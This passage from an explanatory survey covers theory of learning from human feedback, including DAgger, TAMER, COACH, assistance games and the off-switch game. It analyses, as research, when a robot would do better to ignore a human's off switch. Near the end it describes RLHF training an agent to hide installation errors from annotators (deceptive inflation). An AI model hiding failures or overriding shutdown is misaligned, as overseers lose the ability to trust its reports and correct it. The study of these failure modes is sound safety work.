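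Each correction leaves at most half of the list, provided that the links work in both directions. To see why, suppose that the learner proposes $s$, the person corrects it to $s'$, and the link between them has length $\omega$. Let $a$ be the number of listed models that fit the correction and $b$ the number that don't. Each of the $a$ models is closer to $s'$ than to $s$ by exactly $\omega$, and each of the $b$ models is at most $\omega$ further away. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ would therefore change the total distance by at most

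$$\omega\,(b-a).$$

Since $s$ had the smallest total distance, this number can't be negative, so $a$ can't exceed $b$. With $N$ candidates at the start, at most $N/2^k$ remain after $k$ corrections, so $\log_2 N$ corrections are enough.

Ten films have about 3.6 million possible rankings, but the learner needs at most 21 corrections to find the correct one. If it only made the swap in each correction and proposed the result, it could need 45. For 100 films, the figures are 524 and 4,950. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe prove that no method can improve on the learner's worst case by more than a constant factor.

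These figures count corrections, not the effort each one takes. To correct a ranking of 100 films, a person may have to read much of the list, and may have to do so hundreds of times. An ordinary sorting algorithm, which has the person compare only two films at a time, also needs a number of questions proportional to $n\log n$ for $n$ films. Equivalence queries make more sense where corrections take people no extra effort. If someone skips the third and fourth results of a web search and clicks on the fifth, the search engine can treat this as a correction that moves the fifth result ahead of the other two. The same bound on the number of corrections holds for this kind of feedback.

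When $N$ is very large, even a bound that grows with its logarithm can also be too large to be useful. A set of 1,000 messages has $2^{1000}$ possible labellings into spam and not spam, so the bound is 1,000 corrections, no better than labelling every message by hand. The saving comes from prior knowledge, such as knowing that the right rule is one of a million candidates, in which case 19 corrections are enough to find it. For sorting items into groups, a very simple method needs fewer corrections than the general bound. It starts with every item in its own group and merges groups when the person suggests it.

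### Mistaken corrections and models too large to inspect

To allow for mistakes, the learner gives every model a weight instead of deleting models. Suppose the person is right with probability $p$, which must be more than one half. After each answer, the learner multiplies the weights of the models that fit it by $p$ and the weights of the rest by $1-p$. If $p$ is 80%, one answer quadruples the odds of the models that fit it relative to the rest. A model that loses weight because of a mistaken answer can regain it later.

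The number of questions still grows with $\log_2 N$, but its main term is larger by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{1-H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Here $H(p)$ measures, in bits, how much uncertainty the mistakes add to an answer. The factor is 1.9 for a person who is right 90% of the time, 3.6 at 80% and 34 at 60%. Learning a ranking of 100 films from someone who is right 80% of the time therefore takes about 1,900 corrections, plus some smaller terms.

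In this theory, a wrong answer can be as misleading as an adversary could make it, but wrong answers must occur at random. The algorithm relies on this in its last stage, when it shows the person the same proposal many times and judges it by how often they accept it. Someone who misunderstands the task would give the same wrong answer each time. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe acknowledge that a person may also accept a faulty ranking because they never looked at the bottom of it, which makes false acceptance much more common than other errors. They expect that the framework could accommodate this but leave it for later work. They also leave open whether a computer can run the noisy version efficiently for rankings, since the number of weights is enormous.

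A more basic objection is that people cannot inspect some models at all. *Learning from partial correction* (2017) gives the examples of a clustering of a million points, which is too large, and a neural network, which is too hard to understand. It proposes showing the person a random snapshot instead. *Robust Interactive Learning* (2011) considers a similar query, in which the person looks for a mistake in a sample of classified items. Comparing two drafts from a chatbot is much closer to this than to Angluin's original protocol. A sample makes the job manageable, but it usually misses rare faults. If a classifier is wrong about one item in 10,000, a random sample of 100 has about a 1% chance of including a mistake.

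### Copying demonstrations

In imitation learning, an expert demonstrates a task and the learner tries to predict the expert's action in each situation. The training examples come from situations the expert got into, but the finished system acts in situations its own earlier actions led to. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so recordings of the driver contain few examples of how to get back from the edge.

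Suppose the task has $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the expert's action in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the situations in the demonstrations. Over the whole task it has $T$ opportunities to make its first mistake, each with a probability of roughly $\epsilon$. That mistake may take it somewhere the demonstrations never covered, where it could go on making mistakes for the rest of the task, which is at most $T$ steps. The extra cost can therefore be on the order of

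$$T\times\epsilon\times T=T^2\epsilon.$$

With $T=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, this bound comes to 100, which guarantees nothing because it allows a mistake at every step. The likely damage is smaller but still serious. If every step after the first mistake is also wrong, the learner gets an average of 37 of the 100 steps wrong. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a milder example by Kääriäinen, in which the learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The paper's formula for this example, where an error makes every later prediction wrong until another error happens to reverse the effect, gives about 29 mistakes, compared with one for a learner whose errors don't compound.

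### Correcting the learner on its own path

Ross and colleagues' solution is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works like this:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task. For each situation it gets into, the expert provides the action that they would have taken.
3. The learner adds these examples to all the earlier ones and retrains on the whole collection.
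4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, the developer keeps the version that performs best in a separate test.

The learner now gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Suppose the trained learner departs from the expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the situations on its own path. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The learner's cost then exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\epsilon$.

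In the proof, the learner takes over from the expert one step at a time. At first the expert performs all $T$ steps, then the learner performs step 1 and the expert does the rest, then the learner performs steps 1 and 2, and so on. Each handover changes the result only if the learner picks a different action from the expert at the new step, which happens with an average probability of $\epsilon$. A different action adds at most $u$, because the expert still performs every later step. Summing over the $T$ handovers gives a bound of $uT\epsilon$.

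With $T=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the limit is $u$. If we count only how often the learner disagrees with the expert, $u$ is at most 1, and the learner makes about one mistake, compared with up to 100 under the copying bound. If recovering from a steering error takes the equivalent of five bad steps, the limit is 5. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, as when a robot drops a vase at the start, $u$ can be as large as 100, and the guarantee is no better than for copying.

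The comparison slightly favors DAgger, because $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the expert's situations in the copying result and on the learner's situations in DAgger's. A simple controller might have a 1% error rate on the expert's path but a higher one on the wider range of situations that it creates for itself. DAgger's guarantee therefore depends on some available policy fitting the whole collection well. It also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$ and a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) penalty function. Neural network training does not normally meet the convexity condition.

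Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a person supplied the correct steering and the kart could fall off the track. A controller trained only to copy the expert's laps didn't improve with more data, since most of the laps looked alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of about 1,000 examples each, and never after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, the controller trained by copying often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert had always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger learned to get free, but the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, so this result is weak evidence about learning from people. On handwriting recognition, where a wrong letter only slightly affects the guess at the next one, DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. This fits the theory, which predicts a large benefit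 only where mistakes compound.

DAgger requires the expert to say what they would do at every step without being in control, often in situations they would never have got into. Someone turning a wheel that doesn't steer the car may turn it differently than if they were driving. Many robot systems avoid this problem by letting the person take over and recording the intervention. DAgger's guarantee also only compares the learner with the expert, so if the expert always takes a corner badly, DAgger will teach the learner to do the same.

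### Treating approval as something to predict

Sometimes a person can judge how well a task is done without being able to demonstrate it, for instance because a robot has too many joints to control by hand. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, designed TAMER for trainers who signal approval or disapproval while they watch. These trainers have no formula for measuring success, and the learner receives no score from the task.

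A learner can get stuck in a loop if it treats such signals as ordinary rewards and tries to collect as many as possible, which is the simplest way to use them. Suppose the goal is two steps away and the trainer gives one point for each step towards it. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, here by 10% per step. Walking straight to the goal earns $1+0.9=1.9$ points, while stepping forwards and backwards forever earns $1+0.81+0.66+\dots$, or about 5.3. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, whose method is described below, report that earlier researchers often ran into such loops.

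TAMER avoids the problem by not adding up approval at all. Knox and Stone assume that each press already takes long-term effects into account, so the learner only has to predict the trainer's response to each action and choose the action with the highest prediction. In its simplest form, the learning rule after feedback $h$ on action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$\hat H(s,a)\leftarrow\hat H(s,a)+\eta\,\bigl(h-\hat H(s,a)\bigr),$$

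where $\hat H$ is the predicted approval and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. If the trainer does nothing, the prediction stays as it is, since they may have stopped paying attention. The learner doesn't need to try out random actions either, because repeated disapproval eventually lowers an action's score below that of some alternative.

TAMER guarantees only that the learner will behave as the trainer wants if its predictions rank the available actions as the trainer would, even if the predicted values are wrong. The trainer's ranking must also stay the same. The learner can outperform its trainer because judging a task can be easier than doing it. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that a version of TAMER with a deep neural network outperformed its human trainers.

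Knox and Stone suspected that human approval was a "moving target" because trainers would expect more as the learner improved. They chose prediction methods that could follow such changes, but hadn't tested whether they were right.

### Treating approval as a comment on current behaviour

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people's feedback depends on how the learner has been behaving. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain squares. After every step, the worker moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats). The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour over three rounds. In the first two, one group of workers saw the dog walk straight across the forbidden squares, another saw it take a safe but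 roundabout route, and a third saw it take the ideal route. In the last round, all three groups saw the roundabout route.

Workers gave the dog's first step in the last round an average score of 9.8 if their dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if they had seen it take the roundabout route, and −10.8 if they had seen it take the ideal one. Earlier researchers had noticed trainers giving less praise over time, but fatigue could have caused that. Here all the workers had trained for equally long and were judging the same step, so the dog's earlier behaviour is the better explanation.

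MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage of an action. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then carrying on as usual, and let $V(s)$ be the average of $Q$ over the actions that the learner currently tends to choose. The advantage is

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the learner nearly always picks the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of almost 5, so the trainer should praise it. Once the learner nearly always picks the best action, the middle one has an advantage of almost −5, and the trainer should criticize it. By then the best action's own advantage has fallen to about zero, so the trainer can stop praising it.

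The experiment supports the general idea better than this exact formula. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, but the workers gave it an average of −18.3, the lowest of all. They may have compared the dog partly with its past and partly with the ideal route they had in mind. The difference between −18.3 and −10.8 was not statistically significant, so the data don't show whether workers criticize a decline more than a lack of progress.

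The method built on this idea is COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). After feedback $f$ on action $a$, it changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(s,a),$$

where $\pi_\theta(s,a)$ is the probability of choosing that action and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. COACH doesn't store an estimate of how much the trainer likes each action.

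TAMER and COACH respond differently when a trainer gives mild praise for an action they used to praise strongly. Suppose TAMER predicts an approval of 4 for staying still and 3 for moving forward, and the trainer now gives a reward of 1 for staying still. With $\eta=0.5$, the prediction for staying still falls from 4 to 2.5, below the 3 for moving forward, so the learner starts moving forward even though the trainer has only praised it for staying still. Under COACH, if a learner choosing between the same two actions stays still 60% of the time, the same reward raises that probability to 69% at a learning rate of 0.5. MacGlashan and colleagues produced TAMER's failure on a real robot. They had rewarded it heavily for staying still when it saw a ball, and one later, smaller reward for staying still made it drive off.

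They also used COACH to teach the robot five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned three of them and failed on the two that combined simpler skills. This was more a demonstration than a fair test, since the only trainer was one of COACH's inventors and used teaching strategies that it was designed to exploit. The result also depended partly on how each algorithm credited past actions, not just on how it interpreted feedback. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so each button press had to count towards several past actions. One button in COACH gave credit that took nearly four minutes to fade by half, which let the trainer reward a whole sequence at once. TAMER, as they ran it, spread each press over actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learning from raw images in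 Minecraft.

### What COACH guarantees

If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH's updates are equivalent to those of a standard reinforcement learning method and lead to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. To give the exact advantage, a trainer would have to know the learner's policy, including actions it might have taken but didn't. In practice, trainers have to guess the policy from what they see.

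The original COACH can also settle on the wrong policy if the trainer gives a different kind of feedback. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) consider a trainer who reports the immediate reward of each step. In their example, going right earns 10 now, while going left earns 4 now and 10 a step later. If a reward loses half its value with each step of delay, left is worth $4+5=9$ and right is the better choice. The original COACH does not apply the discount, so it computes 14 for left and chooses it.

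Shah and colleagues' version, E-COACH, includes the discount. They prove that it converges for three kinds of feedback: the immediate reward, the advantage, and a signal of whether the action was the one the trainer wanted. It may converge to a local optimum or to a saddle point, where learning can stall without reaching even a local optimum. The proof for right-or-wrong signals also sums feedback over an endless run, so it doesn't rule out the back-and-forth loop described earlier, in which finishing the task ends the praise. In a simulated 10-by-10 grid, E-COACH did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did poorly with immediate rewards, as one would expect of a method that relies on the trainer to think ahead.

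None of these methods can identify which kind of feedback a person is giving. Shah and colleagues cite behavioural evidence that people don't typically report immediate rewards, and the dog experiment suggests that people mix several standards.

The reward models used in RLHF resemble TAMER, so a trainer's shifting standards could affect them too. If a developer pooled scores out of ten from early and late rounds of training, a seven for a weak early model could mean something different from a seven for a strong later one. Comparisons between two drafts are less affected, because an annotator who becomes stricter towards both may still prefer the same one. Annotators' preferences could still change if they start to care about different qualities, such as style once factual errors have become rare.

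### Classifying loops as oracle machines

Equivalence queries, DAgger, TAMER and COACH all give the person real influence over the result, but in other systems the person's role may be a formality. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to tell the difference using oracle machines, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. The theory doesn't assume anything about how the source arrives at its answers. In the paper, the program is the AI system and the source is a person, who may be mistaken, inconsistent or tired.

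The classification depends on what Chiodo and colleagues call a real query. A question counts as one only if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. If the program would end up with the same options whatever the person replied, the question doesn't count. They then distinguish three set-ups:

- In **trivial monitoring**, the program asks no real queries. The person can stop it but can't otherwise affect the output.
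- In **endpoint action**, the program asks exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output.
- In **involved interaction**, the program asks several real queries, with no limit fixed in advance, and uses the answers as it goes along.

Their example is a route planner. Under trivial monitoring, it proposes one route, which the driver can take or ignore. Under endpoint action, it offers several, perhaps the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and the driver picks one. Under involved interaction, the driver says they want to visit their sibling. The planner asks when they want to travel and what they need to bring, and each answer affects the next question. It may suggest taking the train or going on another day.

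An interaction can include many questions and still not be fully involved. If a planner works through a fixed list of 20 yes-or-no questions, the driver could in principle give the same information by choosing once from a menu of $2^{20}$, or about a million, options. The two are almost equivalent mathematically, but no driver could use the menu, and Chiodo and colleagues admit that people "do not operate like abstract oracles".

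They favour involved interaction because it lets the system solve the widest range of problems with a given person. This is a claim about what is possible. It doesn't show that a system that asks more questions will make better decisions, and the same paper describes how people can fail in all three set-ups.

### Five kinds of failure and a trade-off

Chiodo and colleagues sort failures into five categories: the machine, the process and workflow, the interface between person and machine, the person, and outside circumstances such as laws or workplace demands. The categories come mainly from one author's ethics consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups, whose developers tended to blame "human error" for anything that wasn't a technical fault. The authors expect different set-ups to fail in different ways. A person who only monitors is likely to get bored or trust the machine too much. Endpoint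 action depends entirely on whether the person understands the one thing they see. Involved interaction can wear people out, and a long series of exchanges can hide that none of them changed much.

Chiodo and colleagues' main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but repeatedly misidentified her, and it warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. The company also had a poor safety culture, and Chiodo and colleagues object that the operator still bore the legal liability. They class the car as trivial monitoring, although the operator could steer as well as brake, which their definition doesn't allow.

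They also claim an unavoidable trade-off between explainability and responsibility. A system that asks many questions leaves a record of what it considered, which makes the outcome easier to explain. But the person and the machine then influence each other so often that nobody can tell whose contribution caused a mistake. If the person only makes a single decision at the end, their contribution is easy to see, but the machine's remains opaque.

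The paper argues for this trade-off with examples but doesn't prove it. A long record explains little if the questions reveal nothing about how the program works. A simple set-up may also make responsibility look clearer than it is. In the Uber case, the person at the wheel was easy to identify, but the paper itself attributes the crash to causes in all five categories.

### Applying the classification to training

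Chiodo and colleagues exclude human input during training, but their idea of a real query is still useful there. If a developer's filter discards everything one annotator submits, that annotator has no influence, however many questions they answer. But one comparison among a million may count as a real query, because it shifts the trained model very slightly. The definition covers only whether an answer can make a difference, not how much influence an annotator has.

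The three set-ups fit training less well. DAgger, TAMER and COACH are clearly involved interactions, since each answer changes the learner and so affects what the person judges next. Collecting one batch of labels and then training on it falls between endpoint action and involved interaction, in a range that Chiodo and colleagues deliberately leave out. The questions don't depend on the answers, so they amount to one very large question, but the output is a trained model and not the annotators' answer. RLHF with a single round of feedback falls in the same range. It becomes more involved when the developer repeats the process with responses from the updated model, as Meta did for Llama 2.

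Annotators help to change a system's answers but usually can't stop its training, whereas someone monitoring a finished system can stop it but can't change its answer.

The failure categories transfer more easily:

| Category | Example in a finished system | Possible counterpart in training |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Biased or unexpected output | A reward model that gives nonsense a high score |
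| Process and workflow | Too little time to react | Too little time to read each answer |
| Interface | Incomplete information on the screen | A camera angle that hides whether a robot hand is holding anything |
| Person | Tiredness, or too much trust in the machine | Tiredness, or a habit of choosing the reply on the left |
| Outside circumstances | Insufficient resources | A budget that pays for only one opinion per item |

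Only half of the trade-off seems to carry over. Responsibility becomes harder to assign, because thousands of annotators may each have influenced the model slightly, and the developer chose the questions and the training method. But more questions don't make the model correspondingly easier to explain. A route planner asks about the driver's luggage because its next step depends on the answer. An annotator who compares two drafts sees what the model wrote, but the stored choice doesn't show how the model produced either draft or what it learned from that choice.

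## Theory: models in which the machine infers what the person wants

A button press in TAMER or COACH acts on the learner's behaviour fairly directly. In other theories, the press is evidence about a goal the machine doesn't know. The machine considers several possible goals, works out how likely the person's response would be under each, and updates its beliefs about which is right. One theory can cover clicks, physical pushes and spoken instructions. But it needs a model of how people's responses depend on what they want, and if that model is wrong, the machine can become confident about the wrong goal.

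### Every response as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every form of input as a choice from a set of options. To apply the idea, a researcher has to specify two things. The choice set $\mathcal C$ contains everything the person could have done, including options that nobody listed for them. The grounding $\psi$ translates each option into behaviour by the machine, because a reward function can score a robot's path but not a shove or a sentence. The probability of choosing option $c^*$ is then the Boltzmann formula applied to the translated options:

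$$P(c^*\mid r,\mathcal C)=\frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}.$$

Here $r$ is a candidate reward function, and $\beta$ again measures how closely choices follow it. After each choice, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the reward functions that made the choice likely.

In a **comparison**, the options are the two outputs on the screen, and each stands for itself. The formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

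In a **correction**, the options are less obvious. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup over a laptop and someone pushes it 10 centimetres to the side. The choice set contains every push they could have given, including no push. The grounding shifts the planned path by 10 centimetres at that point and bends the rest smoothly to fit, keeping the start and end where they were. The robot then compares this path with the ones that other pushes would have produced. The push suggests that 10 centimetres was enough only if the person could have pushed further. Because all the bent paths end in the same place, the robot can't learn from the push whether it was heading for the right destination.

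With an **off switch**, pressing it counts as choosing the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing counts as choosing the whole planned path. Suppose the robot is about to cross a rug. If the person minds this, finishing the path is worth 2 less than stopping, and if they don't mind, it is worth 1 more. With $\beta=1$, they would press the switch 88% of the time if they mind and 27% of the time if they don't. If the robot starts with a 50% probability that they mind, a press should raise it to 77%, and no press should lower it to 14%.

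The robot can therefore learn from silence here, whereas TAMER and COACH learn nothing from it. But this inference is valid only if the person was watching. If they had left the room, they had no choice to make, and the robot would mistake their absence for consent. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk, noting that the researcher may get an implicit choice set wrong because nobody observes it.

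A robot can also interpret an instruction by considering what the person could have said instead. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. The kind of input a person chooses can be informative too. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it presumably thought a correction wouldn't be enough.

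### A game with a shared payoff

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from their actions, usually assuming that they behave as if the machine weren't there. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two problems with using this method to build helpful machines. First, a robot that watches someone get their morning coffee could learn to get coffee for itself instead of for that person. Second, making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach the robot to make it, because a good teacher would also show it where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot is left on the hotplate.

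Their alternative is a game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It has two players, a human $\mathbf H$ and a robot $\mathbf R$. At each step both see the state of the world $s$ and choose actions $a^{\mathbf H}$ and $a^{\mathbf R}$. A hidden parameter $\theta$ describes what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. Both players then receive the same reward,

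$$R(s,a^{\mathbf H},a^{\mathbf R};\theta).$$

Because the human and the robot share a payoff, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, so no one has to make teaching or learning a separate goal.

In the paper's example, the players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ dollars and a staple $1-\theta$. The human goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot sees this and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. At the start, it considers every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Stuart Russell (2019), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, works through the case of $\theta=0.49$, in which the human very slightly prefers staples:

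| Human makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | $1.02 | 90 staples | $45.90 | $46.92 |
| 1 of each | $1.00 | 50 of each | $50.00 | $51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | $0.98 | 90 paperclips | $44.10 | $45.08 |

Someone working alone would make two staples. But the robot would infer a clear preference for staples from this, since most people who make two staples have a $\theta$ well below 0.49. By making one of each, the human gives up 2 cents and gains $4.10 from the robot's better choice.

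Two staples lead to $92(1-\theta)$ dollars and one of each leads to 51, so one of each is better once $\theta$ exceeds $41/92$, or about 0.446. By symmetry, it stops being better above $51/92$, or about 0.554. The robot can do the same calculation, so when it sees one of each, it can infer that $\theta$ is in that range.

The gain is large only for people who are nearly indifferent. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, teaching adds about 27 cents to a total of $69. A robot that knew $\theta$ from the start would add less than another cent, so a single choice among three options gives the robot almost all the useful information. The robot can also infer too much from that choice. If someone with a $\theta$ of 0.9 makes one of each out of habit, the robot makes 50 of each, worth $50, when 90 paperclips would have been worth $81.

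Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar benefit from teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 random goals per condition. The standard demonstration went straight to the most valuable place and stayed there. The teaching demonstration also visited other valuable places, and the robot did better after observing it. The robot also learned most when its model of the teacher assumed a moderate amount of noise. When the model assumed a perfect teacher, too many goals led to the same path for the robot to tell them apart.

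### Deferring to a person

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) uses this approach to model when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Suppose its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 if the human always decides correctly, because they would stop every bad plan and allow every good one. The robot therefore has a reason to wait when it is unsure whether its plan is good.

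This reason gets weaker as the person makes more mistakes. If they make the wrong decision 30% of the time, waiting is worth 3, and above 40% the robot would do better to ignore them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, which depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the robot and the person both know the full situation. A rational person can then cause the same problem as an error-prone one, because if only the robot has seen that a plan is safe, waiting for permission can only lose value.

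### Why exact solutions are costly

In general, solving a cooperative game in which two players have private information takes time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Assistance games are easier because $\theta$ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a single imaginary coordinator can plan for both players, keeping track only of the state and the robot's beliefs about $\theta$.

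The coordinator doesn't know $\theta$ either, so at each step it must choose an action for the human for every possible value of $\theta$. With three actions and 20 possible goals, there are $3^{20}$ such plans, or about 3.5 billion. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove this exponential factor by using the human's full information. Their method also allows for humans who aren't perfectly rational.

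The remaining computation is still too slow for a robot to do while it works, according to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026). The paper gives an exact solution for problems where one step is enough to resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives an approximation instead. Its two players learn over many rounds and in the long run earn at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for many problems that seem intractable. This is a worst-case limit, and a particular game may be much easier. Approximate methods have since produced assistants for simulated building tasks in Minecraft.

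Computing the solution faster wouldn't ensure that people follow their half of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that programming both players to follow a set policy is "clearly infeasible in reality", though they think the solutions could help train people as teachers.

### Annotators who see only part of what happened

In an assistance game, the human sees what the robot does, but annotators who judge an AI agent's work often see only a summary or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF learns in this situation. The paper assumes that annotators form beliefs about what happened from what they can see, then make Boltzmann choices based on how good they expect it to have been.

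Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average value of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the average value that annotators would attribute to it. With unlimited comparisons, and if the same events always look the same to annotators, standard RLHF favours the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. Let $E^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which annotators overestimate its results, counting underestimates as zero, and let $E^-(\pi)$ be the average underestimate, defined in the same way. Compared with the best policy,

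- a policy shows **deceptive inflation** if it has a higher $E^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$, so it looks better while annotators overestimate it more;
- a policy shows **overjustification** if it has a lower $E^-$ and a lower $J$, so it reduces annotators' underestimates at the expense of real value.

Neither definition requires the model to intend anything.

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, software that needs the driver. The driver alone is worth 1 and both together are worth 11. A failed CUDA installation makes the total −4, or −5 if the agent hides the error message. Half of the attempts succeed. With normal logging, an attempt is worth $0.5\times11-0.5\times4=3.5$ on average. Hiding errors lowers this to 3.

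If the log doesn't mention CUDA, annotators can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If they consider both equally likely, they value a hidden failure at $0.5\times1-0.5\times5=-2$, which is better than the −4 they give a visible one. Hiding errors therefore looks worth 4.5, and RLHF selects it over normal logging. To prevent this, annotators would have to be more than 83% sure that a log that omits CUDA means a hidden failure.

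Such suspicion can cause a different mistake. If only 10% of CUDA installations succeed, the agent should stop after installing the driver. But annotators who are 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure will penalise the agent for stopping, so it learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail.

The main example of overjustification involves installing NumPy, a Python package, with an installer that reports only failures by default. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5, a failure is worth −1, half of the attempts succeed, and an unwanted detailed log subtracts 1 when the installation works. A quiet attempt is then worth 2 on average, and one with a detailed log is worth 1.5. If annotators believe a silent log has only a 10% chance of meaning success, the quiet attempt looks worth −0.25 to them, and RLHF trains the model to produce the detailed log.

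More trusting annotators don't solve this either. Once they think a silent log is more than 30% likely to mean success, RLHF favours not installing NumPy at all, which produces the same silent log with no risk of a visible failure. In this example, no level of trust makes RLHF favour the quiet installation, although that is the best choice.

Lang and colleagues prove that these two failures are the only possibilities when RLHF learns a policy that isn't truly optimal and the truly optimal policy doesn't look best. The proof follows from the definitions, which imply that

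$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=E^+(\pi)-E^-(\pi).$$

The policy that RLHF chooses looks better than the truly best one but is worth less, so the left side must be larger for that policy. This requires a higher $E^+$, a lower $E^-$ or both. A higher $E^+$ in a policy that looks better is deceptive inflation, and a lower $E^-$ in a policy that is worth less is overjustification. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. The chosen policy must gain at least as much from annotators' errors as it loses in true value. In the CUDA example, it gains 1.5 and loses 0.5.

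The theorem doesn't show how often this happens, since the best policy may also be the one that looks best. Missing information alone isn't enough to cause the problem. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaved would know how often it hid failures, and would correctly value, on average, logs that show no failures. But annotators rarely know this about a model that is still changing.

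Hiding information can even be helpful. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) describes a person choosing among ten versions of CUDA. The person sees which versions are available, but only the assistant sees which are compatible with the rest of the system. If the assistant hides the incompatible ones, the person will choose a version that works. A rule that the assistant must never hide information would prevent this.

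### When the true goal is still recoverable

Standard RLHF treats annotators as if they saw everything. If the developer knows what annotators believe when they see each log, the learner can correct for their limited view. Let $G$ list the true value of every possible sequence of events, and let each row of a matrix $\mathbf B$ give the probabilities that annotators assign to those sequences after seeing a particular log. Their choices depend only on the product $\mathbf BG$. If a nonzero list $G'$ satisfies $\mathbf BG'=0$, adding it to $G$ doesn't change any choice, so no amount of feedback can distinguish $G$ from $G+G'$.

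Lang and colleagues show that feedback determines $G$, up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour, exactly when

$$\ker\mathbf B\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma=\{0\}.$$

The first set contains every $G'$ that makes no difference to choices. The second contains every list of values that can come from adding up rewards for individual situations. If the two sets have only zero in common, the goal is recoverable.

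This condition holds in the NumPy example but not in the CUDA one. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so annotators' choices reveal only the average value of the two cases. A goal that greatly overvalues success with hidden errors, and undervalues ordinary success to compensate, would fit the feedback perfectly. The agent could therefore learn to hide errors even if the developer knew exactly what the annotators believed.

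Lang and colleagues tried the correction with a simulated annotator in four versions of these examples. Standard RLHF chose the wrong action in all four, and the corrected method chose the right one in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback left the goal ambiguous. They also prove that when the goal is recoverable, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred goal.

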